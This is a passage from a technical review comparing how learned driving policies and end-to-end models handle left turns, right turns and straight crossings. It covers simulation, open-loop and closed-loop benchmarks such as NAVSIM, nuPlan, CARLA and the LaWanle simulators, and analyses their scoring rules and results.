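The policy in the last row did about equally well on left turns and straight crossings, and better on right turns. With 100 tests each, the 4-point gap between left turns and straight crossings could easily be chance. But the policy was trained on left turns almost twice as often as on straight crossings, which suggests that left turns were harder to learn. When manoeuvres were chosen at random, so that each got about the same amount of training, left turns were 18 points behind.

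The policy also generalised to a new junction. Without further training, it completed 80 percent of left turns, 82 percent of straight crossings and 97 percent of right turns at a single-lane junction in another simulated town, with three other cars present. Three of the other four policies completed almost no manoeuvres there.

### Why studies disagree about the hardest manoeuvre

In *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2021) trained a separate policy for each manoeuvre and found straight crossings hardest. The straight-crossing policy was the least stable in training and had the lowest success rate in random traffic. A year later, the same group considered straight crossings too easy to be worth comparing. Two other studies, described below, also disagree with each other.

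| Study | How other cars behave | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 benchmark by Liu and colleagues | Do not avoid the ego vehicle | 95.9% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| Peng and colleagues, three other cars | React, some aggressively and some cautiously | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Leng and colleagues | Yield according to priority | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Huang | At least some oncoming left-turners do not yield | 98% | 92% | 94% |

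Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the simulated drivers yield. In the 2021 test, the researchers switched off the other cars' collision avoidance towards the ego vehicle, so oncoming left-turners could cut across its path without waiting. They attribute the poor results on straight crossings to these fast left-turners. Two rule-based drivers also did worst at going straight, completing 33.7 and 58.3 percent of crossings against 68.3 and 71.3 percent of left turns. Neither driver learns, so the traffic must have made straight crossings difficult.

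The manoeuvres also faced different traffic during training for the 2021 benchmark. A car turning left met only oncoming traffic, while a car going straight met traffic from the left and oncoming cars turning left. The left turn therefore lacked the traffic from both sides that makes it hard at a real junction without signals.

In *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Huang (2025) trained one policy on all three manoeuvres and also got the lowest success rate on straight crossings. In one example scene, the ego vehicle has to stop for an oncoming car turning left. However, Huang tested each manoeuvre in only 50 traffic flows, and the policy failed one left turn, four crossings and three right turns, which is too few failures to rank the manoeuvres.

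In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the other cars yield according to established road priorities. Under these rules, left turns were hardest, as one would expect when the car turning left has to yield. A claim that one manoeuvre is hardest therefore means little without the yielding rules used.

### Which manoeuvres the safety methods help

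Leng and colleagues report a collision rate for each manoeuvre, based on 500 tests of each. Their policy controls both steering and acceleration, and leaving the road counts as a collision. A second critic estimates the future cost of collisions. If that estimate is above a limit, the system adjusts the action in small steps, up to 50 times, until the estimate is within the limit. The researchers tested this safety component with and without an attention mechanism.

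| Version | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Safety component only | 13.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Attention only | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Both | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

On its own, the safety component roughly halved average collisions across the three manoeuvres. It cut them by 63 percent on straight crossings and 67 percent on right turns, but by only 35 percent on left turns, where the danger was greatest. Leng and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a limited understanding of the scene. Attention helped left turns most, which fits that explanation, since a risk estimate is of little use if the network attends to the wrong cars.

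Huang also reports results for each manoeuvre separately. Huang's system predicts how the surrounding cars would move over the next second if the ego vehicle headed for each of several nearby points, and rules out points that would lead to a collision. With this check, the collision rate fell from 10 to 2 percent on left turns, from 16 to 6 percent on straight crossings and from 8 to 2 percent on right turns. The overall improvement is clear, but 50 tests per manoeuvre are too few to show which one improved most.

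*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the manoeuvre at random and sets separate safety limits for a cyclist who may run a red light, a car close behind and a car alongside. When these limits conflict, it gives more weight to the one most at risk of being broken. Its collision rate is 9 percent, against 16.5 percent for the best competing method, but this main comparison pools the manoeuvres, so it is hard to tell which ones benefit. If a third of the tests were left turns, 9 percent overall could mean 27 percent on left turns and none on the other manoeuvres. Like the pooled safety limit described earlier, separate limits for each road user do not stop one manoeuvre from being much more dangerous than the others.

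Dong and Guo (2025) leave right turns out of *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, reasoning that most junctions have a lane for them. They report a single collision rate for the whole junction, calculated as collisions divided by the number of vehicles that got through. The rate was 0.1 percent with their method and 0.19 percent with an earlier one. Their system also controls every car approaching the junction, so the rate is weak evidence of how safe a single self-driving car would be among human drivers.

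*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports left turns and straight crossings separately, but tests right turns only as part of a longer route. Its method had an average success rate of 96 percent, compared with 87 percent for standard reinforcement learning. About nine-tenths of that gain came from longer routes with several junctions. On left turns, success rose from 92 to 98 percent in heavy traffic but fell from 99 to 98 percent in lighter traffic. On straight crossings, it rose by one percentage point at both traffic levels. A reader who saw only the average could easily overestimate how much the method improves a single left turn.

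### One policy or three?

The main argument for joint training is that the manoeuvres share skills. The transfer experiments showed that a policy trained on straight crossings can also judge gaps on left turns. Joint training should also save effort, because practice at one manoeuvre can improve the others. Huang's system is built for joint training, with a high-level policy that chooses a nearby point to aim for and a low-level policy that learns to drive to such points, which is useful in every manoeuvre.

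The main argument against joint training is interference. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the joint policy was slightly worse on left turns in every version. It was also 1.3 seconds slower on right turns than the separate policy and about a second faster on left turns, so it may be a compromise between the two. A loss of 1.2 points on left turns means 29 failures per 1,000 instead of 17, an increase of 70 percent.

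Interference may be worse when the policy also has to steer. Huang trained an ordinary Q-learning network on all three manoeuvres, and it completed 66 percent of straight crossings but none of the turns. It collided in about a quarter of the turns, so it must have failed the rest without hitting another car, perhaps by leaving the road or running out of time. Interference may have caused these failures, or the network may have needed more training. Training separate networks with the same amount of practice would have shown which explanation was right.

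A car with separate policies needs a way to switch between them. The navigation command can do this, although a late change of route could hand control to a policy when the car is in a position that policy hasn't learned to handle. But engineers can retrain a separate left-turn policy without affecting right turns, whereas they have to test all three manoeuvres again after any change to a joint policy.

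For speed control at a known junction, the evidence slightly favours separate policies over a joint one on left turns and does not clearly favour either on right turns. No direct comparison has tested straight crossings.

### What the simulations leave out

Liu and colleagues supply a fixed path in both their studies, and Peng and colleagues leave the steering to a conventional controller. Only Leng, Huang and Lian and their colleagues let the learned policy steer, and even these policies receive map or route information that a camera-based system would have to infer.

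All these policies also receive the exact positions and speeds of other cars. A real car must estimate them with sensors whose view may be blocked, which probably matters most on left turns.

How the simulated drivers behave may matter even more. A policy trained among cars that always yield can learn to pull out and rely on others to brake, while training among cars that never yield may make it wait too long in real traffic, where drivers often make room. The gradual change in Liu and colleagues' CARLA training exposes the policy to both kinds of driver, but they tested it only among cars that ignored it. Testing the same policy with each kind of driver, on all three manoeuvres, would show how much its success depends on other drivers yielding.

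## Tests on recorded driving: turns compared with straight driving

Programmers decide how simulated traffic behaves, and their choices can change which manoeuvre looks hardest. Open-loop tests instead use recordings of human drivers, with real streets, camera images and traffic, and score a plan without carrying it out.

### One frame and a four-second plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark. The model receives camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command of left, straight or right. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model cannot revise its path, even if another car pulls out after one second.

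The simulation gives the plan five marks between 0 and 1:

- $N$ is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise
- $D$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise
- $P$ is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover
- $T$ is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise
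- $C$ is 1 if acceleration stays within comfortable limits, and 0 otherwise

The score is

$$N \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

A plan that makes 80 percent of the possible progress and passes every other check scores 0.92. A plan that makes no progress but passes everything else scores 0.58, and one that leaves the road scores 0. The score therefore penalises bad steering much more than needless waiting.

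Most recorded driving is so easy that good and bad models get similar scores. On the unfiltered recordings, a rule that holds the car's speed and direction scored 79 percent, and the human drivers scored 91. The developers removed frames where this rule scored above 80 percent. They also removed frames where the human scored below 80 percent, which was often due to labelling errors. On the remaining frames, the rule scored 22 percent and the humans 95. The standard test set, navtest, has about 12,000 of these frames.

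*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and smoothness from one plan to the next. Other cars can now brake for the ego vehicle. The new score does not penalise a rule violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

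The second version also adds a second stage. Before the test, software renders camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side. The model makes a new plan from each view, and the views nearest the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' results.

Testing on rendered views from shifted positions reveals some of the weakness that tests on recorded frames miss. One camera-based model scored 62.3 on real frames, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same frames, and 44.2 on the shifted views. The small first drop suggests that the model planned worse on the shifted views mainly because the car was in an unfamiliar position, not because of rendering quality.

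### How straight driving hides weak turns in nuScenes

Before NAVSIM, researchers often tested driving models on the nuScenes dataset, measuring how far each planned path was from the human driver's and how often it would lead to a collision. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 73.9 percent of nuScenes is straight driving. In these scenes, a model can usually plan well by continuing the car's present motion. Scenes with turns make up 13 percent of the evaluation data.

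Li and colleagues compared several planners, including a small network that received only the car's own motion and the navigation command. They also added a check for plans that cross the edge of the road. The figures are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
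| Own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

The network without cameras matched the two full models on distance and collisions. Blanking VAD's camera images moved its plans only 9 centimetres further from the human path on average, whereas halving its speed input raised the average distance from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. The road-edge check shows more of the danger, since plans that go straight cross the edge over five times as often as UniAD's.

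The imbalance can also lead developers to reject a change that makes turns safer. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner with and without an added task of recognising the road map. The map task cut collisions in turning scenes from 2.25 to 0.78 percent but raised them in straight scenes from 0.40 to 0.91 percent. Overall, collisions rose from 0.59 to 0.89 percent, so the planner without the map task scores better even though it is almost three times as likely to crash in a turn. If turning and straight scenes were weighted equally, the planner with the map task would score better.

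### Scenario labels in nuPlan

To see such differences, researchers need to know what the car was doing in each recording. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Their dataset, nuPlan, has 73 scenario types. Software finds each type by searching for combinations of simple facts, such as a car's speed or the lane it occupies, and people then check 100 examples.

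The types include starting a left turn, starting a right turn, and starting a straight crossing at traffic lights. The table gives scores between 0 and 1 for three planners, all of which receive maps and the positions of other road users. UrbanDriver and the raster planner learned from human driving. The rule-based planner follows the centre of the lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. In these closed-loop tests, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

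| Planner | Test | Left | Right | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | Open-loop | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| UrbanDriver | Closed-loop | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Raster planner | Open-loop | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Raster planner | Closed-loop | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Rule-based | Open-loop | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Rule-based | Closed-loop | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

UrbanDriver's scores differ by only 0.06 between manoeuvres in the open-loop test, but by 0.64 in the closed-loop test. Its weakest manoeuvre is the left turn in the open-loop test and the right turn in the closed-loop test. The rule-based planner does badly in the open-loop test because nuPlan's open-loop score measures closeness to the human path. The closed-loop score measures safety and progress, so a planner can drive acceptably without copying the human. A planner that copies the human closely from recorded positions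 can also fail when it drives.

The labels do not allow a perfect comparison of manoeuvres. The straight crossings all have traffic lights, while the turns can be at any junction. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, so the tight turns along the kerb there are left turns. The rule-based planner also scored lowest on right turns in the closed loop, so those scenes may be hard for reasons other than learned steering.

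Open-loop tests can still detect some distribution shifts. When Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on data from Las Vegas, its open-loop score was 0.91 there, 0.57 in Boston, 0.41 in Pittsburgh and 0.28 in Singapore.

### NAVSIM results for turns

In the supplement to *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues compare 5,511 straight samples from navtest with 2,406 turn samples, in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. They apply the second version's score only to plans made from recorded frames. Cao and colleagues discourage this because it leaves out the second stage.

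Besides WA-JEPA and garage, the comparison includes AutoVLA, a language model that writes its plan as a series of short movements, and DrivoR, which generates 64 plans and picks one. The last column shows the share of turn samples in which the plan leaves the drivable area.

| Driver | Straight | Turn | Difference | Leaves the road in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 94.4 | 87.8 | −6.6 | 3.0% |
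| DrivoR | 92.9 | 84.7 | −8.2 | 1.7% |
| garage | 91.6 | 82.3 | −9.3 | 5.8% |
| AutoVLA | 94.6 | 78.8 | −15.8 | 9.8% |
| Gao and colleagues' policy | 93.5 | 78.6 | −14.9 | 10.3% |
| Human driver | 96.2 | 91.5 | −4.7 | 0.0% |

Every model scores lower on turns than on straight driving. The human driver does too, so part of the difference comes from the scoring. The likely cause is the check for smoothness between plans, which the human driver fails in 29.6 percent of turn samples and 0.4 percent of straight ones. Failing it lowers the score by up to 12.5 points, so it could explain about 3.7 of the 4.7 points that the human driver loses on turns.

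The difference between AutoVLA's scores on straight driving and on turns is more than three times the human driver's. Its plans leave the drivable area in 9.8 percent of turn samples and 1.0 percent of straight ones. Leaving the drivable area reduces a sample's score to zero, so these extra failures on turns account for roughly half of the difference. The overall score doesn't show this weakness. AutoVLA scores 89.2 on all of navtest and garage scores 88.6, although garage is 3.5 points better on turns.

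Gao and colleagues also calculated a turn success rate. A plan succeeds if it turns in the correct direction by at least half as much as the human driver did and passes the checks for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. WA-JEPA, DrivoR, garage and AutoVLA succeeded on 86 to 95 percent of the turn samples. The same four models passed 9 to 68 percent of turns in closed-loop simulators, depending on the model and simulator.

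The samples do not separate left turns from right turns, or straight crossings from other straight driving. They therefore cannot provide a worst-manoeuvre rate.

### Why a good plan is not a completed turn

About half of the turn samples begin when the car is already turning. By then, the human driver has chosen the speed, entered the junction in the right place and started to steer. A model can succeed by continuing this motion, and every model, even a version of garage with no route to follow, succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of these samples.

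Another 873 samples come from before the car starts to turn. Even in these, 92 to 97 percent of plans turned, except for garage without a route, where 83 percent did. The turn is often evident from the scene, so a model can succeed without using its navigation command.

The benchmark's score also barely penalises a model for missing a turn. In one sample, the human driver turned 50 degrees to the right. The version of garage without a route planned to go almost straight ahead and scored 0.95, while the ordinary version turned right and scored 0.98. The plan that missed the turn scored well because after four seconds the car was still on the road and had hit nothing. It would fail under Gao and colleagues' success rule because it did not turn.

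A four-second plan is also too short to cover most of a turn. The stretch that Gao and colleagues score in their closed-loop tests, from the approach to just past the exit, has a median length of 56.5 metres. At 5 metres per second, a car takes about 11 seconds to drive that distance, and a four-second plan covers 20 metres. Several good plans from recorded positions do not show that a model can complete the whole stretch, because each new plan starts from the human driver's position rather than the one the model would have reached.

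As a result, a model can lose a serious amount of ability and still score well on NAVSIM. Removing garage's route lowered its overall score by less than half a point but reduced its closed-loop turn success by 7 to 29 percentage points. *Lao Siji*, by Gao and colleagues, reports that openpilot, a lane-keeping model that cannot turn at junctions, still scores 80.5 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.7 after they trained it further for closed-loop driving.

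Separate scores for turns do not solve this problem. AutoVLA loses far more points on NAVSIM's turn samples than WA-JEPA and DrivoR, yet in closed-loop tests it almost always starts the turn, while the other two more often drive straight on. The open-loop difference mostly reflects where the planned path lies on the road. That matters for safety, but it is a different failure from missing the turn.

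### What open-loop tests are good for

Open-loop tests have the advantage of using images and traffic from actual roads, and each test needs little computation. A model that always gives the same plan for the same input also gets the same NAVSIM score every time, so a developer can tell whether a small change in the score came from the model. *BLUE* (2026) uses NAVSIM for its real-world images, but also uses three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator because NAVSIM does not test long interactions or compounding errors. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) also combines NAVSIM with closed-loop tests, which it runs in HUGSIM.

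NAVSIM also has the advantage of more samples, with 2,406 for turns compared with LaWanle's 269 turns. If the samples were independent, a success rate of 90 percent would have a margin of error of only about 1 percentage point. Samples from the same drive are related, but the estimates are still fairly precise when Gao and colleagues resample whole drives. For example, AutoVLA's 15.8-point difference between straight driving and turns then has an interval of 13.8 to 17.6 points.

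NAVSIM scores also agree with closed-loop scores better than older open-loop measures do. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that a one-stage test explained about 70 percent of the variation in their closed-loop scores, and the two-stage test about 80 percent. The two-stage test needs about 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop test needs 80. But the 83 planners received maps and exact traffic data, and they ranged from simple constant-motion rules to strong planners. Such large differences are easier to predict than the order of leading camera-based models whose NAVSIM scores are within a few points of each other.

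Open-loop tests are therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that a model can turn. If a model plans to leave the road from a position where a human driver was doing well, it has a problem that developers should fix before a closed-loop test. A stricter open-loop turn test would use only frames from before the turn starts, require the plan to take the correct exit, and report left and right turns separately. It would also need longer plans. In NAVSIM, agreement with closed-loop scores improved as plans were extended from two to eight seconds. Even then, the test would not show whether the model could reach the recorded positions itself.

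## Closed-loop tests: how often end-to-end models complete a turn

A closed-loop test shows whether a model can complete a turn when it is doing the driving. Most models now tested this way are end-to-end, meaning that one trained system converts camera images into a planned path or a control action.

### Straight roads and single turns in CARLA

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator of that name and an early closed-loop benchmark that reported turns separately from straight driving. The simulator had two small towns, one for training and one for testing. In the "Straight" task, the goal lay straight ahead of the car, and in "One turn" it lay one turn away. Neither task had traffic. An attempt succeeded if the car reached the goal within the time the best route would take at 10 kilometres per hour. Collisions did not end an attempt, so a car could scrape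 a wall in the turn and still succeed.

The tests covered three systems. The modular pipeline used one network to recognise the road and hand-written rules to plan a path. The imitation policy was the branched network of Codevilla and colleagues, trained on about 14 hours of human driving. The third policy was trained by reinforcement learning for the equivalent of 12 days. The table gives each system's success rate, in percent, in the kinds of weather used for training.

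| System | Straight, training town | One turn, training town | Straight, new town | One turn, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 98 | 82 | 92 | 61 |
| Imitation learning | 95 | 89 | 97 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89 | 34 | 74 | 12 |

The imitation policy drove straight about as well in the new town as in the old one, but its success rate on routes with one turn fell from 89 to 59 percent. Testing only on straight roads would not have revealed this drop. Longer routes do not explain it, because one-turn routes in the new town averaged 170 metres, while straight routes in the training town averaged 200. Unfamiliar weather had little effect in the training town, where the policy still completed 98 percent of straight routes and 90 percent of those with one turn. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the policy handled new weather better than a new town because it had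 trained in several kinds of weather but only one town.

They did not report left and right turns separately. However, the modular pipeline needed an extra camera and a two-step path for left turns, because lane markings disappear inside the junction and the exit lane is further away. For right turns, the forward camera was enough.

### Results by skill in Bench2Drive

Later benchmarks in CARLA focus on traffic situations. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to test several driving abilities separately in a closed loop. It has five routes of about 150 metres for each traffic situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. The car succeeds if it finishes the route in time without a traffic violation.

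Besides the pooled success rate, Bench2Drive scores five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. *iPad* (2025) explains that each skill's score is the average success rate over the situations that belong to it. Papers that use the benchmark, such as *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), report these five scores but no success rates for left turns, right turns and straight crossings. Some routes contain unprotected turns, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), but a model could fail most of them and still score reasonably well on the relevant skill, because that score also covers other situations.

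Regrouping the routes by manoeuvre would help, although five routes per situation is very few. Even if a model succeeds on all five, the Wilson interval for its true success rate extends down to 57 percent.

Two other benchmarks come closer to separating manoeuvres. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates 800 traffic scenes from 15 real junctions and sorts them into 14 types, partly by how the vehicles turn. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) introduces a CARLA test that removes all other traffic, holds every light at green and measures how often the car obeys each command, including "turn left". Because the car has no traffic to judge, a failed turn in this test must be a failure to steer or to follow the command. Repeating the routes with traffic would show how many more turns fail because of poor timing.

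### How LaWanle scores a turn

Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of LaWanle because its computer-game images and small number of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator. They took their 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild recorded streets.

| Simulator | Length of test | Other traffic | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 433 clips of 20 seconds | Replays the recording | 57 |
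| Odyssey | 100 city routes of up to 100 seconds | Replays the recording | 113 |
| HUGSIM | 436 scenarios of up to 100 seconds | Mostly inserted vehicles | 99 |

Odyssey, which Kim, Shin and colleagues released in October 2026, tests models on longer drives through the four cities in the nuPlan recordings. It gives the model a route as a coarse line that often lies outside the correct lane. A model that follows this line without using its cameras to find the lane will hit things. Most of the streets have little traffic, and a collision does not end the drive.

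LaWanle includes left and right turns of about 90 degrees at crossroads and T-junctions, where the recorded human driver made the same turn. Scoring starts 20 metres before the junction and ends 5 metres past the exit. A turn fails if the car leaves the drivable area, even for less than a second, causes a collision with another vehicle, stalls or never reaches the junction. It also fails if the car takes the wrong exit or turns through less than a third of the required angle.

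A turn is usually excluded from the count if another vehicle causes a collision. On AlpaSim and Odyssey, a turn is also excluded if the car hits a queue of vehicles before the junction, because that is a failure to follow traffic. Crossing a lane marking is allowed.

A pass therefore does not mean the turn was safe or legal. A turn can pass even if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, whose paths turning cars often cross. It can also pass if the car runs a red light, and on Odyssey the models that Gao and colleagues checked ran between 32 and 59 percent of the red lights they encountered.

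### Pass rates in three simulators

Gao and colleagues tested six released models of different designs. Five of them, UniAD, AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage, also appeared in the tests on recorded driving. Alpamayo 1.5 has ten billion parameters and writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan. Gao and colleagues also tested their own policy, made by training openpilot further in AlpaSim. The table gives the percentage of turns passed, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

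| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4.3 (0–11) | 9.2 (4–15) | 57.1 (42–72) |
| AutoVLA | 18.6 (7–30) | 12.9 (6–20) | 41.9 (28–55) |
| DrivoR | 13.2 (3–24) | 37.8 (27–49) | 54.3 (35–72) |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9 (2–18) | 33.3 (24–43) | 68.1 (51–83) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0 (52–78) | 28.2 (19–38) | 41.9 (25–58) |
| garage | 54.2 (40–69) | 40.6 (32–50) | 51.3 (34–67) |
| Gao and colleagues' policy | 75.9 (65–86) | 56.4 (47–65) | 46.6 (31–62) |
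| Replayed human drive | 100 (94–100) | 89.4 (83–95) | 88.0 (80–95) |

The released models pass 36 percent of turns on average, but the rate varies widely between simulators. They pass 28 percent on AlpaSim, 27 percent on Odyssey and 52 percent on HUGSIM. WA-JEPA has the best result among these models, 68 percent on HUGSIM, but it passes only 9 percent on AlpaSim.

The replayed human drive passes 88 to 100 percent of turns, and most of its failures come from the test itself. On HUGSIM, the replay hits some of the inserted vehicles. On Odyssey, 12 of its turns leave the mapped drivable area by less than 80 centimetres, because that area ends a metre or more inside the kerb. AlpaSim rebuilt each scene from the same drive, so a perfect result is expected there. Having people drive the turns in the simulators would give a fairer comparison, and Gao and colleagues plan to do this.

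### Turns compared with straight road

Gao and colleagues checked whether the low pass rates reflect bad driving everywhere in these simulators by dividing the straight road on Odyssey into stretches as long as a typical scored turn. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and their own policy completed 87 to 91 percent of these stretches but passed only 33 to 56 percent of turns. UniAD and AutoVLA completed 54 and 67 percent of the straight stretches, so their problems go beyond turning.

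The rule for turns is stricter than the rule for straight stretches, which exaggerates the difference in results. A model fails a straight stretch only if the car leaves the road or causes a collision, but it also fails a turn if the car stalls, takes the wrong exit or never reaches the turn. If we count only road departures and collisions as failures, and only the turns that each model reached, the four better models would complete about 58 to 64 percent of turns, still far below their results on straight road.

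Straight road also makes up 80 to 94 percent of the distance driven on AlpaSim and Odyssey. Depending on the model, failures per kilometre are 1.4 to 7.4 times as frequent in turns as on straight road. A failure rate over the whole distance would still mostly reflect the straight road. The straight stretches do not show how well the models cross junctions, so LaWanle has no success rate for straight crossings.

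### What ends a failed turn

Among the released models, leaving the road accounts for 38 percent of failed turns on AlpaSim, 39 percent on Odyssey and 48 percent on HUGSIM. On HUGSIM, nearly all the cars that left the road hit something beside it, such as a wall or a parked car. Collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault account for only 9 to 10 percent of failures.

The models also fail in different ways. On HUGSIM, WA-JEPA misses the turn in 68 percent of its failed attempts and DrivoR in 51 percent, while Alpamayo 1.5 stalls in 55 percent. UniAD and AutoVLA usually fail by leaving the road. At the point where each first leaves the road or hits something, UniAD has usually cut the corner and Alpamayo 1.5 has nearly always run wide.

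Many of the models leave the road, miss the turn or stall before they have to judge a gap, and light traffic gives them few difficult gaps, so the small share of collisions with vehicles does not show that they judge gaps well. Results for Gao and colleagues' own policy suggest that collisions become a larger share of failures when steering improves. This policy nearly always reaches the junction and takes the turn, and at-fault collisions account for about half of its failed turns on Odyssey and two-fifths on AlpaSim. Some of these collisions may still be steering errors, since a car that runs wide can hit a stationary one.

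A comparison over whole AlpaSim scenes is consistent with this. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues classified each scene in which a model scored zero by the cause of the failure. For models not trained in a closed loop, leaving the road or the route accounted for 52 to 68 percent of these scenes, and at-fault front collisions for 15 to 25 percent. For garage and their own policy, both trained in a closed loop, the two causes were about equally common. These two models also scored zero in far fewer scenes (63 for garage and about 35 for their own policy, compared with 217 to 349 for the other four released models in the study).

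### Why a good result in one simulator may not carry over

Five of the seven models have a home benchmark, one that their developers trained on or used to report results. On average, these models pass 64 percent of turns on their home benchmark and 36 percent on the other two. Excluding Gao and colleagues' own policy leaves a similar gap, with averages of 61 and 32 percent.

Part of this gap on HUGSIM may exist because its turns are easier. UniAD, which has no home among the three simulators, passes 57 percent of HUGSIM's turns, slightly more than DrivoR at home. Comparing models within one simulator avoids this problem. On HUGSIM, the two home models average 61 percent and the other five 48 percent. On AlpaSim, the three home models average 65 percent and the other four only 11 percent. The home advantage is large on AlpaSim but modest on HUGSIM, where it could be due to chance.

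A model may do better on its home benchmark because its training data came from similar streets and cameras. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, trained on recordings from the dataset behind AlpaSim. It probably did not memorise the test scenes, since at least 46 of the 57 turns come from clips its developers had set aside. Developers may also have chosen the version of their model that scored best on the home benchmark. WA-JEPA and DrivoR had not trained on HUGSIM's scenes, so such selection could explain some of their advantage there.

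What looks like poor generalisation could also be the result of poor adapters, the software that connects a model to a simulator. Three of the four released models with a home benchmark ran on that benchmark with software that came from their own developers or with the simulator. Elsewhere, they ran mostly on Gao and colleagues' adapters. However, DrivoR passed only 13 percent of turns on AlpaSim with software from its own developers' group, which counts against this explanation.

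Odyssey is probably the best guide to how the released models would do in an unfamiliar simulator, since none of them was developed in it. No released model passes more than 41 percent of Odyssey's turns, or more than half of the turns it reaches. A higher overall score on the benchmark doesn't always mean that a model passes more turns. According to *Lao Siji*, garage has a higher route score than Gao and colleagues' policy, 55.2 against 49.4, but passes fewer turns.

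### Dangerous events in NavSafe-∞

LaWanle mostly tests steering on ordinary turns, while NavSafe-∞, by Bao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), tests how models handle dangerous events. It has 280 scenarios in 28 categories, all based on recorded drives (*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, 2026). Each scenario replays two seconds of driving before the model takes over (*AutoAgent0*).

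Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies handled 62 percent of these events, while a rule-based planner handled 81 percent. Many learned policies do much worse than the best one. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* reports a success rate of 29 percent for one of them, ReCogDrive-IL, and 31 percent when a method for judging its plans is added.

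Rule-based planners in such tests often receive the exact positions of other road users, which a camera-based model has to estimate. That may have been the case here, so some of the 19-point gap may come from perception, and the gap does not prove that written rules produce better driving than learned policies. The result does show that at least 81 percent of the events can be handled, so impossible scenarios do not explain all of the learned policies' failures.

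Gao and colleagues describe a more direct test of collision avoidance, in which a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle threatened the car. UniAD collided in 89 percent of runs and VAD in 93 percent. These are emergencies, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary junctions. But they suggest that the share of vehicle collisions in LaWanle is low because its traffic rarely creates danger.

### Objections to LaWanle and how well they hold up

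Rendered images did not noticeably worsen garage's plans in a test by Gao and colleagues. They gave it real and rendered images from the human driver's positions in 14 AlpaSim turns, and its plans inside the junction were wrong in only 2 to 3 percent of frames with either kind. Rendered images may still confuse other models, or garage itself away from the recorded path, where rendering is harder. But on Odyssey, images stay clean even far from that path, and the models still fail most turns.

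Camera placement is a more serious problem. Each model was trained with particular camera positions, and on AlpaSim and Odyssey the software has to create some of those views from other cameras. On Odyssey, up to 19 percent of a view was black for four of the released models, and UniAD's rear view was 62 percent black. UniAD also ran without its input for the car's own motion, as in the HUGSIM developers' set-up. Switching that input on raised its overall AlpaSim score from 0.12 to 0.21, so its turning results may be too low.

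Gao and colleagues used their own adapters to connect the models to the simulators in 13 of the 18 combinations of released model and simulator, including all six on Odyssey. As a check, they reproduced published scores for WA-JEPA and UniAD on HUGSIM and for garage on AlpaSim, but their score for DrivoR on HUGSIM was 0.32, compared with a published 0.36 on a smaller set of scenarios. When they ran garage on AlpaSim through the software for their own policy, its pass rate changed by 4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. There is no such comparison for the models with the lowest pass rates.

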